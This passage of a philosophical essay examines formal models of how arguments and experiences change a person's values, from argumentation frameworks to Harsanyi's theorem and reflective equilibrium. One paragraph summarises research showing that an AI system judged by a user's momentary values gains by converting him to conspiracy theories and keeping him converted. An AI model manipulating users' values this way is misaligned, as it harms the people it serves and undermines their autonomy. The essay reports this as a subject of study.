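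Their best illustration of how much can change is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each receives 2. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives 0. Suppose a player's weighing relation adds up the payoffs that count for her. When only her own payoffs count, defecting gives her 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so she always defects. When the other player's payoffs count too, cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects, so she always cooperates, even though her weighing relation is the same.

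Smaller changes are harder to represent. Enjoyment and harm both counted for the woman before and after she doubled the weight she gave to harm, so with a fixed weighing relation she should rank meat and beans as she always did. The argument could reverse her preference only by making some further property count, such as the intelligence of pigs. In a related model, Dietrich and List treat options as points in a space with several dimensions, but there too a person changes in which dimensions motivate her. They contrast this with a model by de Jongh and Liu, in which a person puts properties in strict order of priority. She changes her preferences by changing that order, which would be a change in how the properties matter to her.

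Dietrich and List argue that their model makes definite predictions once someone specifies which motivational states are possible, which situations produce them and what the weighing relation is. Without those details, the model might seem able to fit any behaviour because it allows so many states. Even the weak assumption that no more than three properties can count at once limits a person to 2³ = 8 levels of preference. If someone strictly ranked nine dinners on one occasion, the model and the assumption could not both be true.

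### Whether the change is really learning

An economist who wants to keep preferences fixed can answer that the slaughterhouse story gave the woman information, which changed the probabilities she assigned to more detailed outcomes. Dietrich and List think this works for some changes but not in general. A Bayesian must already give some probability to every outcome she will later take seriously, so she cannot discover a consideration that had never occurred to her. Dietrich and List also imagine an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. Like the smoker who pays to have her cigarettes locked away, he is guarding against a change in what he wants, not against new information.

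Their third objection is that Bayesian learning can only rule possibilities out, so it cannot easily explain people who switch back and forth between two preferences. This has less force for moral argument, because Susan's confidence in the equality of chimpanzees can rise after one lecture and fall after the next, as long as neither settles the matter for certain. The objection applies better to a Bayesian account of the drinker, who may want wine every evening and regret it every morning without any new evidence.

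### Two places where a moral theory can change

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent moral theories with the same two ingredients: which properties matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. On a theory of self-interest, for example, only properties that affect the agent matter, and more is better. On utilitarianism, everyone's welfare matters, and the weighing relation adds it up. Someone can move from self-interest to utilitarianism as the player in the prisoner's dilemma did, by starting to count other people's welfare and still adding. An argument about whether fish can be wronged concerns which properties matter, while an argument about how many fish would outweigh a pig concerns how those properties are weighed.

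Dietrich and List separate a theory's reasons from its verdicts. They represent the verdicts as a rightness function, which assigns to each situation the set of permissible options. Their example, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a rule of politeness against taking the biggest slice of cake. If the host offers a big, a medium and a small slice, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, she may take only the small one. No fixed ranking of the slices produces both verdicts, because the medium slice would have to tie with the small one in the first case and rank below it in the second. The rule becomes simple once the relevant property is being the biggest slice on offer, which depends on the situation.

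The ranking can be preserved by building the whole situation into each option, so that "medium slice with a big one available" and "medium slice with no big one available" count as different options. But if no option can occur in two situations, some ranking will fit any set of moral verdicts, for the same reason that U(h, x) is compatible with all behaviour.

Two moral theories can also agree on which acts are right in every case but disagree about why. Dietrich and List cite Derek Parfit, who argued that his favourite versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism recommend essentially the same acts. If he was right, an argument that converted someone from one of these theories to another would change what she thinks makes an act right without changing what she does.

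### Arguments that attack other arguments

Neither part of this representation describes how one argument answers another. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon starts from Dung's earlier model of a debate as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon adds a set of values, links each argument to the value that accepting it would promote or defend, and gives the audience a ranking of the values.

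An attack on an argument succeeds unless the audience ranks the value behind that argument above the value behind the attacking argument, so it always succeeds when both rest on the same value. In Bench-Capon's first example, one side argues that higher income taxes promote equality and the other that enterprise deserves its reward. Someone who puts equality first can agree that enterprise deserves a reward and still support higher taxes, because for her the attack on her argument fails.

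A set of arguments is a consistent position if no successful attack occurs within it and its members defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. The audience accepts the largest such set. Each ranking of the values gives exactly one largest set if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments based on the same value.

Bench-Capon applies this to a case from the legal literature. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, and he uses some of her insulin. The debate over whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation involves six arguments, which rest on the value of life or the value of property. The names in the table are only labels.

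| Argument | Value | Attacked by | If life ranks first | If property ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: a person may use others' property to save his life | Life | Compensation, Danger | Reject | Reject |
| Compensation: whoever takes property must make good the loss | Property | Poverty | Accept | Accept |
| Poverty: Hal may take it even if he cannot pay, since nobody should die of being poor | Life | Theft, Risk | Reject | Reject |
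| Theft: even starvation is no recognised defence for stealing food | Property | Necessity | Accept | Accept |
| Danger: Hal puts Carla's life at risk by using her insulin | Life | Compensation | Accept | Reject |
| Risk: nobody should save himself by endangering someone else | Life | Necessity | Accept | Accept |

Suppose the debate at first contains only Necessity, Compensation, Poverty and Theft. Someone who ranks life first accepts Necessity and Poverty, because the property arguments' attacks on them fail. Necessity and Poverty defeat Theft and Compensation, so she thinks Hal owes Carla nothing. Someone who ranks property first accepts Compensation and Theft instead.

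Now a third person points out that Carla may need the insulin herself, and that nobody should save himself at another's risk. For the woman who ranks life first, Compensation cannot defeat Danger because Compensation rests on the lesser value. Danger defeats Necessity because both rest on life. With Necessity defeated, Theft and Risk have no remaining attacker. Risk defeats Poverty, the only argument that attacked Compensation. She therefore now accepts that Hal must replace what he took, though she still ranks life above property.

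Ranking property first leads to the same conclusion by different steps. Poverty then cannot defeat Compensation, which defeats Necessity and Danger. Theft and Risk are also accepted, and Poverty is rejected. Compensation, Theft and Risk are accepted under both rankings, and Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. He concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it.

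The reason is easiest to see in a circle of three arguments. Suppose a property argument attacks one life argument, which attacks a second life argument, which attacks the property argument. If property ranks first, the second life argument's attack fails, so the property argument stands. If life ranks first, the property argument cannot defeat the first life argument, which therefore defeats the second. That removes the property argument's only attacker, so it stands again. Bench-Capon extends the result to longer circles with an odd number of arguments and two values, though some of the guarantees no longer hold with three values.

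"Objectively" is a strong word for a conclusion that is independent of the ranking of values but depends on which arguments are in the debate. If Carla were a pharmacist without diabetes, Danger would drop out, and the ranking would again decide whether Hal owes her anything. Bench-Capon then adds that other diabetics may rely on her supplies, that she is well stocked, and that Hal could not have known this. With these arguments added, Compensation again survives under both rankings. The result also depends on treating any two arguments from the same value as equally strong. Danger defeats Necessity because both concern life, even though Hal is about to fall into a coma and Carla may only run short. Someone who weighed the size of the two risks could reasonably disagree.

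Because the audience's ranking stays the same, the framework explains how argument changes someone's conclusions without changing her priorities, which a defender of the fixed-function view can accept. Kampik and Nieves (2025) note in *Disagree and Commit* that different rankings can also represent different perspectives within one agent. In their example, arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. An agent whose only preference is for *a*'s value over *b*'s accepts *a* and *d*, and one with the opposite preference accepts *b* and *d*. If a speech moved someone from the first ranking to the second, her values would change and she would draw a different conclusion from the same four arguments. The framework has no rule for when such a change happens.

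### Choosing a worldview

Economists have proposed such a rule. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. Each worldview has its own utility function, and a person can also hold a mixture, with weights on the different worldviews. When she considers adopting a new one, she asks how she would act under it and gives it the score

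(1 − λ) × (value of that action under the new worldview) + λ × (value of that action under her present worldview).

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. A person with a low λ has a flexible mindset, since she gives more weight to how she would see things after the change.

An ambitious lawyer might value her career at 4 and a simple life in the country at 0. If she converted to a worldview centred on simplicity, she would value her career at 1 and the simple life at 8. Keeping her present worldview scores 4, while converting and moving to the country scores 8(1 − λ). She therefore converts if λ is 1/4, which gives a score of 6, but remains a lawyer if λ is 3/4, which gives 2. Once converted, she never returns, because going back scores at most 4 and staying scores 8.

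Bernheim and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A person keeps her worldview if no other would make her as happy with her way of life and λ is close enough to 1. People who naively expect to keep whatever worldview they choose next can change several times, but they cannot cycle, because each time they change how they live, they move to a worldview that rates its favoured life higher than the previous one rated its own.

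Rigid people can still change gradually. Suppose the simpler worldview would also make the lawyer enjoy her career more, at 6 instead of 1, because she would stop worrying about promotion. With λ at 3/4, converting all at once still scores only 2. But she could adopt a mixture with one third of the weight on ambition and two thirds on simplicity. Her career and the simple life would then each be worth 5.33 to her, so she could stay at her firm. The mixture scores 1/4 × 5.33 + 3/4 × 4 = 4.33, slightly better than staying as she is. From there, full conversion scores 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 5.33 = 6, which beats 5.33. If she looks only one period ahead, she gets to the country in two steps. Someone who cares more about later periods takes more and smaller steps, because she foresees where they lead. Bernheim and colleagues prove that when one worldview makes a person happier with everything she might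 do, she eventually adopts it unless she gives no weight to how she would see things afterwards.

In this model, an argument could affect the lawyer by introducing her to a worldview she had never considered, or to the halfway position. A preacher who could not persuade her to leave her firm might persuade her to care less about promotion. But a sound case for simplicity and a confused one would have the same effect if they introduced her to the same worldview, because she chooses a worldview by what it offers her, not by whether it is correct. At λ = 0 she would even welcome the operation that made Yudkowsky's programmer crave iron atoms, if it left her satisfied enough. At λ = 1 she would never choose a worldview that led her to act against her present values.

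The rule also needs a common scale for the two worldviews. Halving both numbers under the simpler worldview would not change a convert's preferences, but it would cut the lawyer's score for converting from 8(1 − λ) to 4(1 − λ), and she would no longer have a reason to convert. Since the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, the numbers have to measure something she can compare across worldviews, such as happiness.

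### What stays fixed

Each of these models has a part that argument cannot change. In Dietrich and List's model it is the weighing relation, and in Bench-Capon's it is the audience's ranking of values. Bernheim and colleagues allow the most to change. In one extension of their model, a person chooses her future flexibility along with her future worldview, but the rule she uses to choose stays the same.

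A defender of the fixed-function view could say that the fixed part is the person's true utility function, and that her apparent values were only its products. Dietrich and List show that their own model can be read this way if the woman's perception varies instead of her preferences. When only taste counts, she perceives steak and curry as the same thing, much as someone who cannot tell a latte from a flat white is indifferent between them. Her preferences over dinners as she perceives them never change, and the weighing relation describes those preferences. Both versions predict the same choices. Dietrich and List think that choosing between the versions is partly a matter of taste, and that psychologists may have to decide which better describes what goes on in her mind.

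This translation supports the fixed-function view less than it seems to. Any model that predicts how values change must hold something constant, because its predictions come from the constant part, so finding a constant part is evidence about modelling rather than about people. To support the fixed-function view, the constant part has to rank outcomes for the person, as a utility function does. Her earlier choices should then turn out to be mistakes by standards she already had.

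The insulin debate passes this test because the woman who put life first had overlooked the danger to Carla, so by her own ranking she was wrong to excuse Hal from paying. The lawyer's conversion fails it because she was not mistaken when she was ambitious and valued her career more than the simple life. Her rule for choosing a worldview does not rank the two lives until some worldview assigns numbers to them. The two views differ in kind here because she has acquired a new terminal value.

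The woman who stopped eating steak is a harder case because the answer depends on what her weighing relation represents. Dietrich and List allow two readings. It may record judgements she already makes about which sets of properties are better. In that case, she already thought a tasty meal that required killing an animal was worse than a plain one that did not, and the argument only reminded her. Or it may record a disposition to prefer beans if the animal's death came to matter to her. Someone who has never eaten olives may be disposed to like them after the tenth one, but that does not mean she likes them now. On the second reading, the argument gave her a new concern, so her values are fixed in name only.

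Which account is right also matters to anyone acting on another person's behalf. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can influence the people they serve. They represent a person's changing values as a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind. A single function can always cover every case if the description of the world includes the person's state of mind, but they point out that this does not settle which of the person's values to use in judging the outcome.

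In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now hates the idea and would value the first exposure at -100, but once converted he would value each further exposure at +100. If the system judges each moment by Bob's values at that moment, then over more than two steps it does best by converting him and keeping him converted. If it judges everything by his original values, it should never start. Both standards are fixed functions of Bob's whole history, but they lead to opposite treatment of him.

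Even if the fixed part is only a disposition, it limits what argument can achieve. With the two properties and the weighing relation above, the woman at dinner has only four possible rankings, one for each motivational state. She doesn't prefer the steak to the curry in any of them, so no argument that only changes which of the two properties count could make her prefer it.

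## Which moral systems a person can come to hold

In the commenter's model, the woman at dinner has many more than four possible rankings, because argument can shift the weights on her value systems by any amount. If she has one system for enjoyment and one for animals, the admissible set is a line from caring only about enjoyment to caring only about animals. With a third system, the set would be a triangle.

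This set still excludes many moral systems. No choice of weights can make her prefer an option that both systems rank lower, or value an old forest for its own sake if neither system does. The commenter also didn't explain why her overall values should be a weighted average, when she might instead favour whichever concern is faring worst, but a theorem from welfare economics gives a reason.

### Harsanyi's theorem

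In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) considered societies whose members want different things. He assumed that each member's preferences and society's preferences all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He also assumed a Pareto principle, that if every member finds two prospects equally good, they are equally good for society. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, possibly plus a constant.

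Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests that the members could also be a person's future selves, or the moral theories she is unsure between. When the members are value systems within one person, the premises become claims about her psychology. Each system must be able to rank gambles. Her concern for animals, for example, must rank a small harm that is sure to happen against a 10% chance of a large one. This is a demanding requirement for something like a mother's love. Her preferences as a whole must also meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which the commenter conceded real people may not satisfy. The Pareto principle means that she has no concerns beyond those of her value systems.

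*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the theorem for two people sharing fruit, and the same steps work for two value systems. Suppose each system scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that (0.8, 0.4) is a dinner that scores 0.8 for enjoyment and 0.4 for animals. Let U be her overall utility, with U(0, 0) = 0 and U(1, 1) = 1. The next step is to compare two gambles on a coin toss.

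| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gamble | (0.8, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Split gamble | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.4) |

Enjoyment has an even chance of 0.8 or 0 in both gambles, and animals have an even chance of 0.4 or 0. Neither system prefers either gamble, so by the Pareto principle neither does she. Their expected utilities must therefore be equal, which gives

U(0.8, 0.4) = U(0.8, 0) + U(0, 0.4).

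Let w stand for U(1, 0) and v for U(0, 1). The enjoyment system is indifferent between a certain 0.8 and an 80% chance of 1, while animals score 0 either way. By the Pareto principle again, U(0.8, 0) = 0.8w, and by the same reasoning U(0, 0.4) = 0.4v. So U(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8w + 0.4v, and in general

U(e, a) = we + va.

Since U(1, 1) = 1, the weights add up to one, as they do in the commenter's model.

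This version assumes that outcomes such as (0.8, 0) are possible. Hänni proves the theorem without that assumption by treating each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the overall list were not a combination of the systems' lists, some small shift in the probabilities would change her expected utility without changing any system's, which the Pareto principle forbids.

The strength of the Pareto principle determines where the line ends. If the principle covers only cases of indifference, the weights can be negative, and a person who wanted all her concerns frustrated would satisfy it. Hänni rules this out by requiring a person to consider one option at least as good as another whenever it is at least as good according to every system. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also require her to prefer an option that is better according to one system and no worse according to the others.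 That removes the ends of the line, because a system with zero weight could not break a tie. An argument could then make animals matter very little to her, but could not make her stop caring about them entirely. Hänni's version fits the commenter's model better, since people do seem to lose concerns altogether.

One can also doubt that she should be indifferent between the two gambles. The split gamble guarantees that one of her concerns will get something, while the joint gamble might leave both with nothing. If she prefers the split gamble for that reason, her values are not a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but deny it for gambles. Hänni thinks the human mind probably has preferences that none of its parts has. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when preferences violate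 the Pareto principle only slightly, the result is still close to a weighted sum.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi did not identify the weights. Every point on the line satisfies his premises, but this doesn't show that argument can move a person to every point. For example, her weight on animals might never fall below 0.3, whatever anyone said to her.

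Peitler and Schlag fix the weights by adding further conditions, including anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences. The resulting rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Applied to value systems, it would shrink the admissible set to a single point, but where that point lies depends on the range of options. If the woman can have only beans or meat, each system gives 1 to the dinner it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the dinners tie. Suppose she can also have foie gras, which she enjoys as much as beans but which does four times as much expected harm as meat. On the animals' scale, beans still score 1 and foie gras scores 0, but meat rises to 0.75. Adding a dish she would never order therefore makes meat beat beans by 1.75 to 1.

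A second version of the rule rescales over all possible options instead of only those on the menu. This prevents the reversal but makes her weights depend on the worst cruelty she counts as possible. Anonymity is also less attractive within a person than between people. Impartiality is a reason to give two citizens equal standing, but it is hard to see why a taste for meat should have the same standing as an objection to cruelty.

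### Values that no weights can represent

The number w in the proof is the probability of (1, 1) at which she would find a gamble between (1, 1) and (0, 0) exactly as good as getting (1, 0) for certain. If her values are incommensurable, meaning she cannot compare them on a common scale, there may be no such probability. Over some range of probabilities, she finds neither option better, but she does not find them equally good either.

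A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Relative to beans, meat scores 4 for enjoyment and −3 for animals, so if enjoyment has weight w and animals 1 − w, meat's advantage is 4w − 3(1 − w) = 7w − 3. Suppose her weights range from 0.3 to 0.6, and she prefers one dinner only if every weight in the range favours it. Meat's advantage then runs from −0.9 to +1.2, so she can't rank the two. A sauce that makes the beans 0.1 more enjoyable shifts the range to −0.93 to +1.14, and she still can't rank them. If she had been exactly indifferent, the sauce would have made her prefer the beans.

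Her preferences violate completeness, the requirement that she can compare any two options. Economists have extended Harsanyi's problem to preferences like these. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces that work to Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, who let each party have several utility functions at once. This change enlarges the admissible set in the commenter's model, which now contains ranges of weights as well as single points. Argument can now also make a person less sure how her values compare.

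Absolute priority violates a different condition, continuity, which concerns gambles between a best and a worst outcome. Suppose she puts animals first and lets enjoyment decide only between dinners that are equally good for animals. She then prefers a gamble between (1, 1) and (0, 0) to a certain (1, 0) if the chance of (1, 1) is above zero, because the gamble is better for animals. If the chance is zero, the gamble is just (0, 0), and she prefers (1, 0). Continuity requires some probability that makes the gamble exactly as good as (1, 0), and for her there is none.

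Giving enjoyment a weight of zero doesn't represent her either, because she would then be indifferent between good beans and burnt ones. A tiny weight doesn't represent her either. With 0.01 on enjoyment and 0.99 on animals, a meat dinner gains her 0.04 and loses her 9.9 if the animals can suffer. She would eat it if the probability that they can suffer were below about 0.4%, whereas someone who gave animals absolute priority would refuse it at any probability above zero.

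Many people profess moral systems of this kind, such as one with an absolute rule against killing the innocent. The mathematics can accommodate them. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) obtains a sum like Harsanyi's without assuming continuity or completeness, by letting utilities be tables of numbers rather than single numbers. Hänni also finds it unclear whether deontological theories, which are based on duties, amount to preferences over ways the universe could be.

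The set of weighted averages is too small, because the commenter defined the admissible set by what a person can believe, and people do believe in absolute rules. The commenter could reply that hardly anyone lives by an absolute priority, since people who say that no convenience is worth a life still drive to the shops, but the definition depends on what people can believe rather than how they act.

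### An innate moral grammar

Human psychology may limit the set in a different way. The psychologist Marc Hauser, in *Moral Minds* (2006), and the legal scholar John Mikhail, in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), argue that people are born with a moral grammar. They model this on Noam Chomsky's theory that children learn whichever language they hear, but innate principles allow only certain kinds of rule. In the moral version, the mind automatically works out who caused a harm and whether they intended it or only foresaw it, then applies rules to the result. On this view, cultures differ over details such as which killings are justified, but a child can acquire only moralities with certain kinds of structure.

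Much of the evidence comes from dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman, Young and colleagues put several versions to thousands of people online. About 85% thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person, but only 12% thought it permissible to push a man into its path.

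In another pair of cases, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley must be stopped before it reaches them. The diversion was acceptable to 56% of people when a man's body would stop the trolley, and to 72% when a heavy object behind him would stop it and his death was only a side effect. Most people could not state a principle that explained their answers, just as most speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad et al., 2020) later found the same order in every country: diverting the trolley was the most acceptable option, followed by diverting it onto a loop where a man's body would stop it, and then pushing a man into its path.

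However, a shared pattern need not be innate. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols et al., 2016) argues that children could infer such distinctions from the examples they meet. Suppose a rule against causing harm covers 10 kinds of case, and a rule against causing or allowing it covers 20. If all the examples a child hears involve causing harm, each is twice as likely under the narrower rule, so three examples favour it by 2³ = 8 to 1. The role of intention also varies more than the grammar might lead one to expect. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared ten societies and found that people in all of them took some account of intentions, but how much varied greatly.

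The evidence concerns intuitive judgements, and this matters more for determining which moral systems a person can come to hold. A utilitarian can find pushing the man repugnant and still conclude that it is right. If people can accept a theory that ignores the difference between a means and a side effect, an innate preference for that difference does not rule the theory out, though it may keep the theory from ever feeling natural.

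Even if the grammar only limits what feels natural, it would do more than shrink the commenter's line. It could exclude a weighted average that treats accidental and deliberate harm alike, and allow an absolute prohibition that no weights can represent.

### Reasons a person can reach

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a limit based on reasoning. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what he already cares about could motivate him to do it. What he cares about includes his loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as his desires. Deliberation is sound only if it does not depend on false beliefs. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

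Williams thought deliberation could change a person's motivations as well as find means to satisfy them. A person can gain or lose a motivation by vividly imagining what an option would be like, or by working out what would count as an entertaining evening. The woman might come to value an old forest for its own sake, which lies outside the commenter's line, because she already admires cathedrals that took centuries to build. Someone who admired nothing of the kind might be unable to reach that value, so the admissible set differs from person to person.

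Williams's example of someone whose existing motives give him no route to a reason is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life and cares nothing for the family tradition. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain what someone does when he acts on it. If Owen came to see a reason unconnected to his existing motives, reasoning would have to give him a new motive. But his reasoning would have nothing to start from, so whatever changed his mind would be closer to a conversion.

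Christine Korsgaard replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She agreed that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage or depression can stop someone from taking even an obvious step towards his own goals, but he still has a reason to take it. So Owen's indifference doesn't by itself show that he has no reason, because that depends on what reason requires. If reason includes a moral principle, as Kant believed, every rational person can reach that principle from any starting point.

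Korsgaard is right that Williams cannot rule out such a principle merely by pointing to people it fails to move. Her reply does not show that one exists, but she tried to show this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that when I act for a reason, I treat my ends as worth pursuing because I have chosen them. She concluded that I must value the capacity to choose ends, which she called humanity, and that I cannot consistently value it only in myself.

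The last step is the hardest to accept, because someone could value his own capacity on the grounds that it is his. Korsgaard answered that reasons are public in the way word meanings are, so I cannot treat your reasons as mere noise. But a selfish person could understand your reasons and still give them no weight. If her argument succeeds, respect for other people is in every rational person's admissible set. If it fails, whether a person can come to respect others depends on what he already cares about, as Williams thought.

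Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system that accepts an argument through a series of physical steps. For any such system, one can describe another that does something different at one of the steps. This applies to logic as well as ethics, so a possible mind could believe "A" and "if A, then B" without ever concluding B.

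The argument is therefore less damaging to morality than it may seem, since nobody gives up logic because a possible mind ignores it. One participant in an online discussion of the idea suggested considering only minds that can function. A mind that reasons "I don't want to die, this poison would kill me, so I should drink it" would soon die. Another participant replied that a functioning mind can also benefit from ignoring a sound argument, for example when someone's job depends on not understanding it.

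Moral arguments seem more like the kind a mind can profit from ignoring. A thief, for example, can reason well about locks and alarms while ignoring arguments against stealing. Korsgaard claims only that rational minds should accept her argument, so she can grant that some possible minds would reject it. But she then has to show what the thief has got wrong. Yudkowsky's conclusion does not settle how much humans agree. They might all be able to reach the same moral system from motives they share, even if other possible minds could not.

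### New values and legitimate change

In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people have to form new values because their minds are limited. Nobody starts life knowing everything they might encounter, so people keep meeting things they have no attitude towards. Her examples include modern contraception, space travel and, if anyone develops them, artificial wombs. She holds that taking a view about something truly new requires a change of values.

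This does not quite follow, because existing values can settle questions about new things that share features with old ones. A woman who first hears of laboratory-grown meat can judge it by how it tastes and whether it hurts animals. Ammann's argument is stronger where existing values leave a question open. In one of her examples, Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying anything false, and later decided that misleading people with true statements was dishonest too. She could instead have concluded that white lies were acceptable. Her original value was compatible with either conclusion, so neither would have been merely a discovery of what she had valued all along.

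Ammann counts refinements like this as changes of value, along with replacing a value and adding a new one. She answers the objection that a deeper, fixed value such as pleasure might explain them all by arguing, like the critics of fixed tastes, that such a value could fit any change. If she is right, the admissible set changes during a person's life, as new experiences add possibilities and a choice like Clara's may remove others.

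Which moral systems a person can come to hold also depends on which causes of change are allowed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) describes moral views as products of genes, culture and experience, and raises the question of which further influences should count as reflection. Reading moral philosophy presumably should count and brain damage presumably shouldn't, but psychedelic mushrooms and stirring sermons are harder to classify. If everything counts, a person could come to hold almost any moral system that a human brain can support. The word "yourself" in the commenter's phrase "you can bring yourself to believe" suggests something narrower.

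Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no interest in jazz until a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

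The criterion therefore applies to how a person comes to hold a moral system, not to the system itself. A love of jazz stays in the legitimate part of the admissible set despite Elsa's experience, because Daniel came to it freely. A moral system is excluded only if every way of reaching it involves something like the cult. Williams's limit would probably allow Daniel's change as well, since Daniel's suspicion gives him a starting point for deliberation. *Premise one* relies here on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can rationally pursue a value that they so far grasp only dimly. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

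Requiring that people always be able to turn back from a change in values seems too strict. A reader of Ammann's work compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A monk may take permanent vows because he knows his resolve will weaken, and both his present and later selves may be glad he did. Ammann saw the appeal of such cases but thought that abandoning legitimacy risked much worse outcomes. She accepted that her criterion would sometimes forbid a change for the better, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. The criterion is also hard to apply to children, who cannot direct the upbringing that gives them their first values. It makes more sense for judging how people revise values they already have than for judging where those values came from.

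People who disagree about values may also disagree about which procedures for revising them are legitimate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, one possible procedure for any moral view is simply to adopt that view. Choosing between procedures requires further values, and a procedure for improving those would raise the same problem. Even an agreed procedure might lead to several stable views, partly because the order in which a person hears the arguments can matter. The essay suggests trying many starting points and procedures to see which final views are most common, but the result depends on which minds are used as starting points. Among arbitrary minds, those that want more suffering might be about as common as those that want less, while minds that evolved in social groups would mostly want less.

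## How fitting principles to intuitions changes the intuitions

Many moral philosophers favour revising moral views by a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgements about what is right and wrong and looks for a principle that accounts for most of them. Where the principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principle and her judgements fit. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who applied it to rules of logic, and the name to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

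Rawls thought that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from single situations up to first principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a judgement expresses a person's moral outlook, while a principle is a proposed description of that outlook. We normally correct a description that doesn't match what it describes, but in reflective equilibrium a person may instead change her outlook to match the description, as one reader of *Fake Utility Functions* did after writing down a short version of their own morality.

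### A formal model of the process

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this description into a computer model. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of yes-or-no questions and the logical connections between their answers. The person's commitments are the answers she accepts, and she may leave some questions open. Her theory is a consistent set of answers, called its principles, and its content is everything those principles imply.

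Three quantities measure how good her position is. Account measures how closely the theory's content matches her commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is high when she has kept most of the commitments she started with. If there are N questions,

account = 1 − (D/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)².

D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication that she has not accepted. The theory has k principles and m implications, counting the principles themselves. L is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, so acquiring new ones costs nothing. The achievement function combines the three:

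Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where no α is negative and they add up to one. The αs describe how she reasons about morality, not how much she cares about animals or enjoyment.

She first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends, because there are finitely many positions and every change raises Z.

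### An example with four questions

Suppose a woman thinks that it is wrong to beat a dog for fun, wrong to force-feed geese for foie gras, and fine to eat pork. She considers the principle that it is wrong to make animals suffer for our pleasure. Assume everyone agrees that farmers make pigs suffer and that people eat pork for pleasure, so the principle condemns all three practices. The four questions are whether the principle is right and whether each of the three practices is wrong. The αs below come from Beisbart and colleagues' examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

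| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle | 0.89 | 1 | 0.963 |
| Her judgement about dogs | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Her judgements about dogs and pork | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.902 |
| All three judgements | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.861 |

Faithfulness is 1 in every row because she has not changed her commitments yet. The principle contradicts her judgement about pork, which adds a penalty of 1, and she has not yet accepted the principle itself, which adds 0.3, so its account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.89. A list of all three judgements matches her commitments almost perfectly, but it needs three principles. She chooses the principle, and no other theory scores higher.

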